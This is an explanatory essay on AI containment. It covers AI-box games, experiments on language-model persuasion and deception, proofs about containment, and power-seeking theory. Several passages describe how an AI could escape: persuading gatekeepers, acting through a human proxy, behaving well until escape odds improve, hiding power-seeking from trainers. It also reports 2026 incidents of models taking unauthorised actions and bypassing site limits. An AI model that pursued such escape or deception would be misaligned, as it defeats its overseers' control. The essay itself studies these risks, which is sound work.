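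An example with invented numbers shows how much keeping the logs secret weakens the evidence. Suppose a sceptic sees a 5 per cent chance that a skilled human can ever persuade a determined gatekeeper by means that would also work outside a game. The sceptic thinks the reported wins are ten times as likely if this is true as if it is false, since collusion, play-acting or an appeal to publicity could also have produced them. The wins then raise the odds from 1/19 to 10/19, which is a probability of about 34 per cent. If independent readers had examined the logs and excluded most of the other explanations, the wins might be 100 times as likely if the claim is true, and the probability would rise to about 84 per cent.

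### The motive that the players brought with them

Better records of these games still would not show whether a real AI would want to escape. Every AI player set out to escape because that was how to win, so a thousand published games with trained gatekeepers would measure only how well someone who wants to leave the box can argue for it.

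## How persuasive are today's AI systems?

In every known AI-box game, a person played the AI. Researchers have since tested real language models as persuaders, often against paid humans, and the models have usually been more persuasive. These experiments show how much a model can influence people through text alone, although none of the participants were guarding an AI.

### A quiz with a persuader in the chat

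Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran a live quiz with 1,242 participants in the United States for *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (later retitled *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*). Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers. About a fifth of them worked alone. The others discussed every question with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee.

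Some questions were ordinary trivia. Others paired a true answer with an invented one, such as a civilisation called "Shiamesh", or asked about events two weeks in the future, such as the temperature in New York. Quiz takers knew their partner might be an AI and that its input might not help them. The table shows the share of questions they got right.

| Persuader | When arguing for the right answer | When arguing for the wrong answer |
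|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| None (quiz takers working alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, both when it argued for correct answers and when it argued for wrong ones. Its deception lowered people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice the drop caused by human deception. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, and people facing a deceptive Claude did only slightly better. They still rejected its wrong answer more often than they accepted it, on questions where most of them had little reason to hold firm.

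Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than human persuaders, and the gap narrowed by about a point with each further question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for a wrong answer. After people had stayed at least 80 per cent sure of the right answer on such a question, they followed Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

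A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, gave a weaker result. The researchers recruited no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with those from the first study, using only the two kinds of question that appeared in both. People followed DeepSeek 62.6 per cent of the time and humans 59.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. DeepSeek was clearly ahead only when it argued for wrong answers, which people accepted 34.7 per cent of the time, against 28.2 per cent for human persuaders. Across all the questions in the follow-up, people whom DeepSeek tried to mislead answered 57.8 per cent correctly, compared with 75.3 per cent for people working alone.

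### Shifting political opinions

Two large studies of political persuasion came out in December 2025. The one in Science, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The most persuasive off-the-shelf model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that a system combining the best model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

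The Nature study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested conversations about real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), reports that David Rand and colleagues matched 2,306 Americans with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The chatbot slightly strengthened the views of people who already agreed with it, and had a larger effect on those who opposed its candidate. According to a summary of the paper, the effects were much larger than those usually reported for political advertising, and about a third of the change remained more than a month later.

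In both studies, the models persuaded mostly by supplying facts and evidence. In the Science study, models told to do this produced an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Appeals to the listener's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the listener added only about 0.4 points, which is surprising if one expects an AI to win by exploiting each person's particular weaknesses. But the models had only survey answers and a few minutes to use them, whereas a boxed AI might spend months with the same gatekeeper.

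In the most persuasive conditions, about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Deliberate lying did not seem to help, though, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use information. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

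### Newer models against experts

The contest with debaters and canvassers that Clark summarised in *Import AI* is the best evidence on models from 2026. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Their human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The listeners did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

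| Persuader | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

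The AI wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Much of current models' advantage therefore seems to come from how much they write, and they have not been shown to produce arguments that no human could think of.

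This is only mildly reassuring for a laboratory. Limiting the length and speed of an AI's messages might remove its advantage over expert humans, but Yudkowsky won three of his five games while typing at human speed.

The AI also persuaded people to give away money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, they gave 21.3p more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, and 6.6p more after talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

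The effects faded, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

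### Does persuasion come with intelligence?

The argument that a superhuman AI would be more persuasive than a human assumes that persuasiveness grows with general ability. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this assumption with five models and no human participants. One model played Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, while another gave it advice meant either to help it or to make it fail. The researchers gave the adviser a correct solution from a planning program so that it would not need to be good at the puzzle to give persuasive advice.

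Robinson and colleagues measured how well each model solved ten puzzles alone, how often it changed another model's result in the intended direction, and how well it followed good advice while ignoring bad advice, which they called vigilance. GPT-5 solved 100 per cent of the puzzles and Grok 4 Fast solved 98 per cent. But GPT-5 was the most persuasive and most vigilant model, while Grok 4 Fast ranked second from last at malicious persuasion and last at vigilance. They found no significant link between puzzle-solving and either of the other two abilities, and concluded that a model can be good at one of the three without being good at the others.

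Their figures do not rule out a link between puzzle-solving ability and persuasiveness. Across the five models, the correlation between the share of puzzles solved and the overall persuasion score is about 0.77, which is high but not statistically significant with so few models. It falls to about −0.05 without Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver and the least persuasive adviser. Claude Sonnet 4 gave helpful hints when instructed to mislead, so its low score may partly reflect unwillingness to deceive.

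The study is good evidence that a model can excel at one demanding task without excelling at persuasion. It is much weaker evidence about superhuman AI, which would presumably excel at persuasion too. However, an AI that was superhuman at mathematics or programming might still be no more persuasive than an ordinary person. A laboratory would have to measure its persuasiveness separately, because other test scores, high or low, would not show how persuasive it was.

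### Can people learn to resist?

Yudkowsky's gatekeepers knew what their opponent wanted. The participants in the Nature study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still did. Because all of them knew this, the study cannot show whether the effect would have been larger if they had not known. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

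Specific reasons for distrust seem to reduce an AI's persuasiveness more than general ones do. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions over three rounds of conversation, and was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. The quiz takers who had seen through one of Claude's deceptions also followed it less afterwards. A gatekeeper who had caught a boxed AI lying would probably be harder to persuade than one who had only read that AIs can lie.

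People have to notice the lie first, and they are bad at this. In the contest with expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had made things up. Knowledge of the issue helped only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable listeners and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones.

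Warnings had uneven effects on the Sokoban players too. When the researchers told the players that the adviser might be malicious, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from being easily misled to ignoring most of the bad advice. Grok 4 Fast, which could solve almost every puzzle alone, still did much worse with the adviser. Evidently, a language model can be misled even when it can work out the right answer itself and has been warned that its adviser may be lying.

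None of these experiments gave listeners sustained practice in resisting an AI. The coaching for debaters taught them to persuade, which is a different skill. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how much a laboratory could gain by training its gatekeepers, and the gain could be large.

### From an opinion to a forbidden act

Shifting survey answers by 13 points is very different from persuading a guard to let an AI out. The participants had no duty to refuse, no colleagues to consult and little to lose. Most of the political studies measured stated opinions, which may be a poor guide to behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI could raise the share of people signing a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But they saw no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes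 most also changed behaviour most.

A simple model illustrates how the effect of persuasion depends on people's initial willingness to act. Suppose their willingness to take some step follows a bell curve, they act if it passes a threshold, and a conversation with an AI raises everyone's willingness by half a standard deviation. If the threshold is at the original average, the share who act rises from 50 to 69 per cent. If nearly everyone regards the step as out of the question, so that the threshold is four standard deviations above the average, the share rises from about 3 to about 23 in 100,000. The act is then about seven times as likely as before, but still very rare.

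These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how far from the threshold a real gatekeeper would start. The AI might also avoid the threshold by persuading the gatekeeper that the step is harmless or authorised. The quiz is a better guide to this danger than the political studies, because people who followed Claude to a wrong answer unknowingly reduced their chance of a bonus.

The fact that the effects fade over several months also offers little protection, because a guard may need to stay persuaded only long enough to connect a cable.

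The experiments make it quite likely that a current model could make some gatekeepers more sympathetic to releasing it. They do not show that it could persuade a trained, forewarned gatekeeper to break a firm rule when doing so would have serious personal consequences. The AI-box games come closer to that situation, because some gatekeepers gave in even though it cost them real money. But the persuader was human, and the disaster that a release might cause was imaginary.

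The obvious next step is a controlled AI-box experiment with a real model as the AI and people as gatekeepers. A search of research preprints found no such experiment, although there may be one outside the preprints searched.

Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could pay gatekeepers well for refusing, train half of them, and compare the AI with skilled human players under the same rules. They would need far more games than Yudkowsky played, particularly if releases were rare. Even if 300 gatekeepers all refused, the true release rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, because at that rate 300 refusals in a row would happen about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

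## Can an AI be both contained and useful?

Even a gatekeeper who never gave in would not settle the matter, because people build an AI to use what it produces. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument on the companion site to If Anyone Builds It. They write that an AI's owners could easily stop it from affecting the world by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never letting anyone near them. But such an AI would be "safe, but useless", because it could not do what its builders wanted, such as cure cancer or invent things.

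Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a useful boxed AI that may talk only to a woman called Alice. Her employers hope to get technology from the AI, through her, that no human could have invented. To produce it, Alice almost certainly has to do many things she does not fully understand. For instance, she might build a device from the AI's instructions, knowing its purpose only from what the AI has told her. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the AI can now act in the physical world through Alice.

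Even if Alice is completely loyal and refuses every request to release the AI, the device she has built could do something she did not expect. Her employers could inspect the device first, but Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to examining a machine built by an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick them.

David Chalmers reached a similar conclusion in 2010. He imagined a "leakproof" simulated world, where an AI could act freely but nothing could get out, and argued that this was impossible or at least pointless. An AI is of no use or interest to people unless it affects them in some way, and they must at least be able to observe it. Once they observe it, information has leaked out of the simulation, and that information can influence what they do next. Chalmers also worried about information leaking in, because an AI that knew enough about its observers could work out how to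 get them to release it. Some information would inevitably get in, since the AI could draw conclusions about people from the design of the world they had built for it.

Both arguments show that a useful AI must have some influence, but not that it must have enough to do serious harm. That depends on what people do with its output. A yes-or-no answer can only choose between two plans. If the operators wrote both and would be content with either, the most a hostile AI can do is pick the worse one. That could still be bad, because the AI may see a flaw that the operators missed. But twenty such answers can pick one of about a million plans (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), far more than anyone could examine, and a full engineering design contains far more information than twenty answers. The danger grows with the amount of output that people act on without understanding it, which in Alice's case is large.

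### The proof that containment is "incomputable"

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues tried to prove mathematically that total containment is impossible. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. This definition is stricter than keeping the AI in a locked box. A strategy that blocked every action would be perfectly safe but would not qualify, because it would also block harmless actions.

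A perfect strategy of this kind would need a program, which they call Harm, that can correctly determine whether running any other program would harm humans. They show that Harm cannot exist because it would also solve the halting problem, and no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict in every case whether a program will stop or run for ever. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a second program that applies it to itself, then runs for ever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs for ever". The prediction would be wrong either way.

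The proof of Alfonseca and colleagues builds on Turing's result:

1. Suppose that Harm exists, and that it always finishes and always gives the right answer.
2. Take any program *T* with any input *I*, and ask whether *T* stops when run on *I*.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and, if that ever finishes, does something that is certain to harm humans.
4. Running *T* harms nobody in itself, so HaltHarm does harm if *T* stops, and only then.
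5. Use Harm to examine HaltHarm. If the answer is "harmful", *T* stops. If it is "harmless", *T* runs for ever.
6. Harm has now solved the halting problem for an arbitrary program, which Turing showed to be impossible. Harm therefore cannot exist.

Nobody has to run HaltHarm for the proof to work. It is enough that someone could write it.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof is sound, but it does not show that any particular AI cannot be contained. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge explained why in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every possible program, but engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though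 no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

A designer could therefore run only programs that have been proved safe. A checker that approves only programs it can prove safe will never approve a harmful one if its proofs are correct. The theorem means it will inevitably reject some harmless programs too, but the designer needs only one useful program to pass. Melo, Máximo and colleagues point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that infinitely many programs could pass. A designer can start with a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it.

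They also show that the question becomes decidable for an AI that always stops and takes inputs of a fixed length, since one could in principle try every input and judge every output. This is infeasible in practice because even a 40-character message, at eight bits per character, has 2³²⁰ (about 10⁹⁶) possible versions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Someone would also have to define which outputs are acceptable, which Melo and colleagues call the main practical difficulty.

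Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection about particular programs. They assumed that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, and argued that formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified) works only for highly restricted programs. They thought an AI restricted enough to verify could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. CSER replied that people could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that even an AI able to run any program would have reasons for choosing which ones to run, as humans do.

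Current practice is closer to what Alfonseca and colleagues assumed. Today's agents constantly write and run new code, and no developer is known to have proved that a large language model is harmless. This is a serious obstacle to running only AIs proved safe, but it comes from how developers build AI and the limits of current methods. Turing's result does not prevent anyone from building AI differently.

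Physical isolation avoids the problem, because a computer that cannot affect the outside world is contained whether or not anyone can predict what its program will do. The proof relies on this in step 4, where running *T* harms nobody because a Turing machine (the idealised computer used in such proofs) is isolated from the external world. Alfonseca and colleagues began by assuming that people could perfectly contain a superintelligence while experts tested it, and asked whether the experts could guarantee that it was harmless. Their theorem is about the decision to let an AI act, so it cannot show that an AI would break out of a sealed box.

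The preprint *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) called "such containment" impossible in principle. The published version was more careful and referred to "total containment". The paper drew the modest practical conclusion that, in the best case, people would have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful. The Max Planck Society's press release had a much blunter title, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

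Yampolskiy argued in *On Controllability of AI* that safety cannot be partial when the possible harm is existential, so he would not accept even a small error rate. That is a good reason to worry about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. But an AI with that chance of escaping is far from certain to escape, and the theorem does not imply that the chance is any higher.

### Answers that people can check

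Alice's difficulty is that she cannot check what she is building. But people can check some kinds of output without knowing how the AI found it. If an AI gives two factors of a 600-digit number, anyone with a computer can check them by multiplying.

The most impressive example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Nobody could have read that in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

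The checks did not require anyone to trust Claude or Alpöge. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, and several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the proof. The final checks ran on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered with them.

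The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also checked all 175,187 files and found no errors, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He ran his check with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. His use of Claude hardly matters here, since other people got the same result and he published his scripts. But if the AI were a suspected adversary, nobody should rely on a check that it had helped to run.

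The episode shows that people can verify an enormous piece of AI work before anyone understands it, though it did not test containment, because Claude was not a boxed AI trying to harm anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares thought it hopeless to inspect a superintelligence's inventions, but people can check its theorems if they can state exactly what they want proved. They can't do this for most of what they want from AI. For example, nobody has a formal definition of a drug that is safe for patients or a policy that makes a country better off. A proof that software meets its specification also doesn't show that the specification is right.

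People may also want more than the verified fact. Mathematicians want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true, and within two days Rubinstein had posted a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. A reader who looks for ideas in an AI's output is exposed to much more than a single "true" or "false". That is probably harmless in pure mathematics, but it would be riskier if the ideas were about how to build the next AI.

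In *Relevant limited AI*, Yudkowsky and alexei describe a shielded AI that produces only proofs, which a simple program checks and then discards, so that people learn only whether each theorem is provable. They accept that people might be able to contain such an AI, but object that nobody has proposed a plan that could save the world using only knowledge of which theorems are provable. In Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an imaginary conversation about the same kind of AI, one speaker suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and the other asks how that would save the world. The conclusion is that concrete plans for a restricted AI often turn out to be either not very safe or not very useful.

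By "useful", Yudkowsky means useful enough to prevent a catastrophe, including one caused by somebody else's unrestricted AI. A laboratory might be satisfied with much less, such as an AI that could only prove theorems. That would still be valuable to mathematicians and to programmers who want proof that their software works. So an AI can be both contained and useful in the ordinary sense. Whether it can be useful enough to stop other people from building a dangerous AI is a much harder question, and the Riemann proof does not help answer it.

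### A box that only has to hold for a while

Supporters of boxing also have a reply that does not depend on checking every output. They never meant the box to be permanent, and a system is easier to contain for three months than forever. Chalmers suggested keeping early systems in a simulated world and leaving them there if they turned out to have undesirable properties. Otherwise, the barriers would be removed in stages, starting with limited communication. Researchers would learn something at each stage before taking the next risk.

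Yampolskiy once advised the opposite, that people should never let an AI out of its box. Such a box would have to work indefinitely, and by 2020 he was calling limits on an AI's capabilities temporary measures at best.

The main weakness of a temporary box is that researchers must eventually decide whether to release the AI. An AI that suspected it was being tested might behave well until the test ended, so even if the box held, researchers could wrongly conclude that the AI was safe. Temporary containment is useful only if they can use the time to find out what the AI would do outside, for example by examining its internal workings as well as its behaviour. It is unknown how well they could do that with a superhuman AI.

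### Will developers contain their AI at all?

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question "Can developers just keep the AI in a box?" with "They won't." The two point to the money that connected systems earn, and argue that a company that held back from connecting its AI would leave the future to a more reckless competitor.

Since AI systems acted without authorisation on real computer systems in summer 2026, developers have tightened containment in testing and training. Anthropic describes its changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own cybersecurity tests, and it paused some of the riskier training for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed the tests and most of the training, under new rules that cybersecurity tests should have no internet access by default. Anthropic admitted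 that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence. In October it cut live web access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model, and to pause the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time.

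Some of this took engineers away from product work. In April, months before the incidents, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. It did this partly to keep outside attackers from stealing its models. Still, the company chose security over some product development in a fierce race, which suggests that companies don't always put short-term profit first.

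But these measures mostly apply to models that are still in testing or training. Afterwards, companies use the models heavily themselves and sell them to customers, who connect them to email, code and the web. Anthropic wrote that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown its traditional controls on access and monitoring. "They won't" is therefore too strong for testing, but it describes what happens after release quite well. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given some models to selected partners first and slowed or paused some training and releases, "but neither is stopping".

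A developer might treat a superhuman AI more cautiously than today's products, especially after a serious accident. But it would also have more to gain from connecting the AI to outside systems, and more reason to fear that a competitor would do so first. Anthropic has called for the industry to adopt a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of AI development as soon as possible, which suggests the company does not expect one developer's restraint to be enough.

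## Would a superhuman AI want to get out?

A real AI would need its own reason to get out, unlike the people who played the AI in the games. The best-known argument is that almost any goal would give it one, because escaping would help it achieve that goal.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play chess. He thought that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety. These actions would serve its goal, since it can't win games while turned off and can play better with more computers.

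The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals, he wrote, raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples included survival, acquiring resources, self-improvement, and keeping one's final goals unchanged. Escape could help with all of these. A copy on someone else's server would be harder for the AI's operators to delete or retrain to pursue something else, and there are far more computers outside the box than in it.

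*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why an AI would try to survive: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off before it has done so. But it has no obvious reason to leave the building. How much an AI would gain from escaping depends on its goal, which the thesis does not specify.

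### Counting the goals that favour escape

Suppose an AI can reach one final state by staying in its box and three others by leaving. Each state gets a value drawn at random from the same distribution, and the AI chooses the state with the highest value. All four states are equally likely to have the highest value, so the AI leaves three times in four. With *n* states outside, the chance that it leaves is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99 per cent for 99 states.

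The same count works without random draws. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states, one value to each. The 4 lands inside the box in six of them and outside in 18.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general version. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The agent's actions, and sometimes chance, determine where it goes next. A discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. An agent is optimal if no other way of acting would collect more reward.

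They define the power of a state *s* as the average amount that an optimal agent could collect from there, across many possible sets of rewards:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*))

Here *V*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward in the example is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that has committed itself to the box has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and an agent that has just left has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

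Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about choosing between two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If the options after one action include a copy of all the options after the other, then for any set of rewards, at least half of the ways of rearranging them favour the action with more options, leaving ties aside. They also showed that agents maximising their average reward over the long run tend to avoid shutdown, which is usually a state with no exit and so offers very few options. In Pac-Man, for example, most possible sets of rewards make it best not to run straight into a ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring. A box that the AI can never leave is similar to shutdown if it offers far fewer lasting options than the world outside.

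The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. When γ is 0, the agent considers only the next state. Staying and leaving each lead to one next state, so neither has an advantage, no matter how many options come later. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman AI systems are rarely optimal, and that most real tasks involve information the agent cannot see. They expected their main conclusions to hold anyway but had not proved it.

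### The cost of getting caught

The count also treats leaving as free of risk. An AI that operators catch in the attempt might lose whatever it had. Suppose that, by its own goals, staying is worth 0.9, a successful escape is worth 1 and capture is worth 0. If *p* is its chance of success, leaving has the higher expected value only when

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 > 0.9

so it should leave only if its chance of success exceeds 90 per cent. In general, the chance has to exceed (stay − capture) / (success − capture). The table shows how that threshold changes with the AI's circumstances.

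| Circumstances | Staying | Success | Capture | Leaves if its chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| The AI can achieve little in the box | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| Operators are about to delete it anyway | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Operators put a captured AI back, with no other penalty | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0% |
| The AI can almost complete its task in the box | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
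| Breaking a limit costs the AI 0.05 by its own goals | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 95% |
| Breaking a limit costs the AI 0.1 or more | 0.9 | 0.9 or less | −0.1 or less | It never leaves |

Risk changes the result of the four-state example too. Suppose again that the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that capture is worth 0. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* is worth *p* times the best value outside the box. That best value averages 3/4, so the chance that staying in the box is worth less than an attempt is 3*p*/4. If escape is certain to succeed, 75 per cent of these random goals favour it, as before. If it succeeds half the time, only 37.5 per cent do. A majority favour an attempt only when its chance of success is greater than two in three.

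This kind of caution protects people only while escape is risky for the AI. An AI that stays put when it has a 60 per cent chance of success might leave once the chance reaches 95 per cent, even if its goals haven't changed. It could also be waiting for a better opportunity, so months of good behaviour would not show that it was content to stay.

A bounded goal weakens an AI's motive to escape but does not necessarily remove it. If an AI wants only to prove one theorem and has a 99 per cent chance of doing so in the box, escape can add at most one percentage point, which is too little to justify a risky attempt. But if it could get out with almost no risk, and extra computers would raise its chance to 99.9 per cent, it would still leave. It would stay only if it treated 99 per cent as good enough or cared about something besides the proof.

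That something could be respect for the limits its operators set. In the table, success is worth only 0.1 more than staying, so the AI would stay even if escape were certain to succeed, as long as it put a penalty of at least 0.1 on breaking those limits. The penalty has to grow with the value of success. If success were worth 10, it would have to be at least 9.1, and no fixed penalty is enough for an AI whose goal has no upper limit. An absolute rule against breaking limits avoids this problem, but the AI could still ask its gatekeeper to lift them, and a very persuasive AI might get out that way.

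### Objections to the argument

LeCun objects that AI has no drive to dominate because it did not evolve, which is partly an objection to anthropomorphism. Turner and colleagues cite his 2019 article with Zador as an example of this view, and reply that the tendency they proved comes from the structure of the environment. Their agents have no instincts and avoid shutdown because it cuts off rewards, just as the coffee robot does. This is a good answer to the claim that a machine needs a survival instinct before it will try to survive.

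The theorem does not answer the rest of LeCun's case. If intelligence supplies only the means to a goal, people supply the goal, and some goals make staying in the box the best choice. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem cannot settle the remaining disagreement, which is about how reliably developers can give an AI the goals they intend.

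David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticised such theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and returned to them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He divides Bostrom's thesis into the claim that power would help agents achieve many goals and the claim that many agents would therefore pursue it. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI could likewise see the advantages of escape and still decide against it.

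He adds that an AI would have to pursue power to an extreme degree before it permanently disempowered humanity. That is a strong point against predictions of catastrophe, but escape requires a much weaker drive for power. An AI could get past a barrier to finish a task without wanting to control anything afterwards.

Thorstad also questions what anyone can learn by rearranging an agent's values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a person who prefers robbery, but does not show that he could easily have become that person. Listing more crimes would add many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making him more likely to commit one. Similarly, we can learn little from the 18 orders out of 24 in the example about an AI whose training has favoured some goals over others.

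A defender of the theorem can accept this and still worry about how training works. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that seeking power often leads to results that people reward. If trainers penalise only the power-seeking they can see, they may teach an AI to do it more discreetly. The paper also mentions experiments from 2023 in which language models that researchers had trained to maximise their score in a game took the most power-seeking actions. So training may not give an AI goals that favour staying in the box, even though it makes those goals less random.

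Thorstad is more optimistic, partly because language models understand morality well. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that an AI need not take a badly worded goal literally. It is weaker evidence of how a model would act when nobody was asking it about ethics, because an AI can know the right answer and still act differently.

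His most inventive objection is to the counting itself. In his "Dreamland" problem, operators replace the single shutdown state with a huge closed network of harmless states, in which an AI might count sheep for ever. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that under most rearrangements of the rewards, the AI does best by going in and never coming out. The same change works on the four-state example. If the box has six final states and the world outside has three, the best one is inside two times in three.

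Thorstad argues that this leaves the theorem's defenders with two unattractive options. They can accept that AIs would tend to enter Dreamland, which would make the danger easy to fix. Or they can say that a clever AI would see that all those states are much the same, but then the number of states isn't a good guide to its behaviour.

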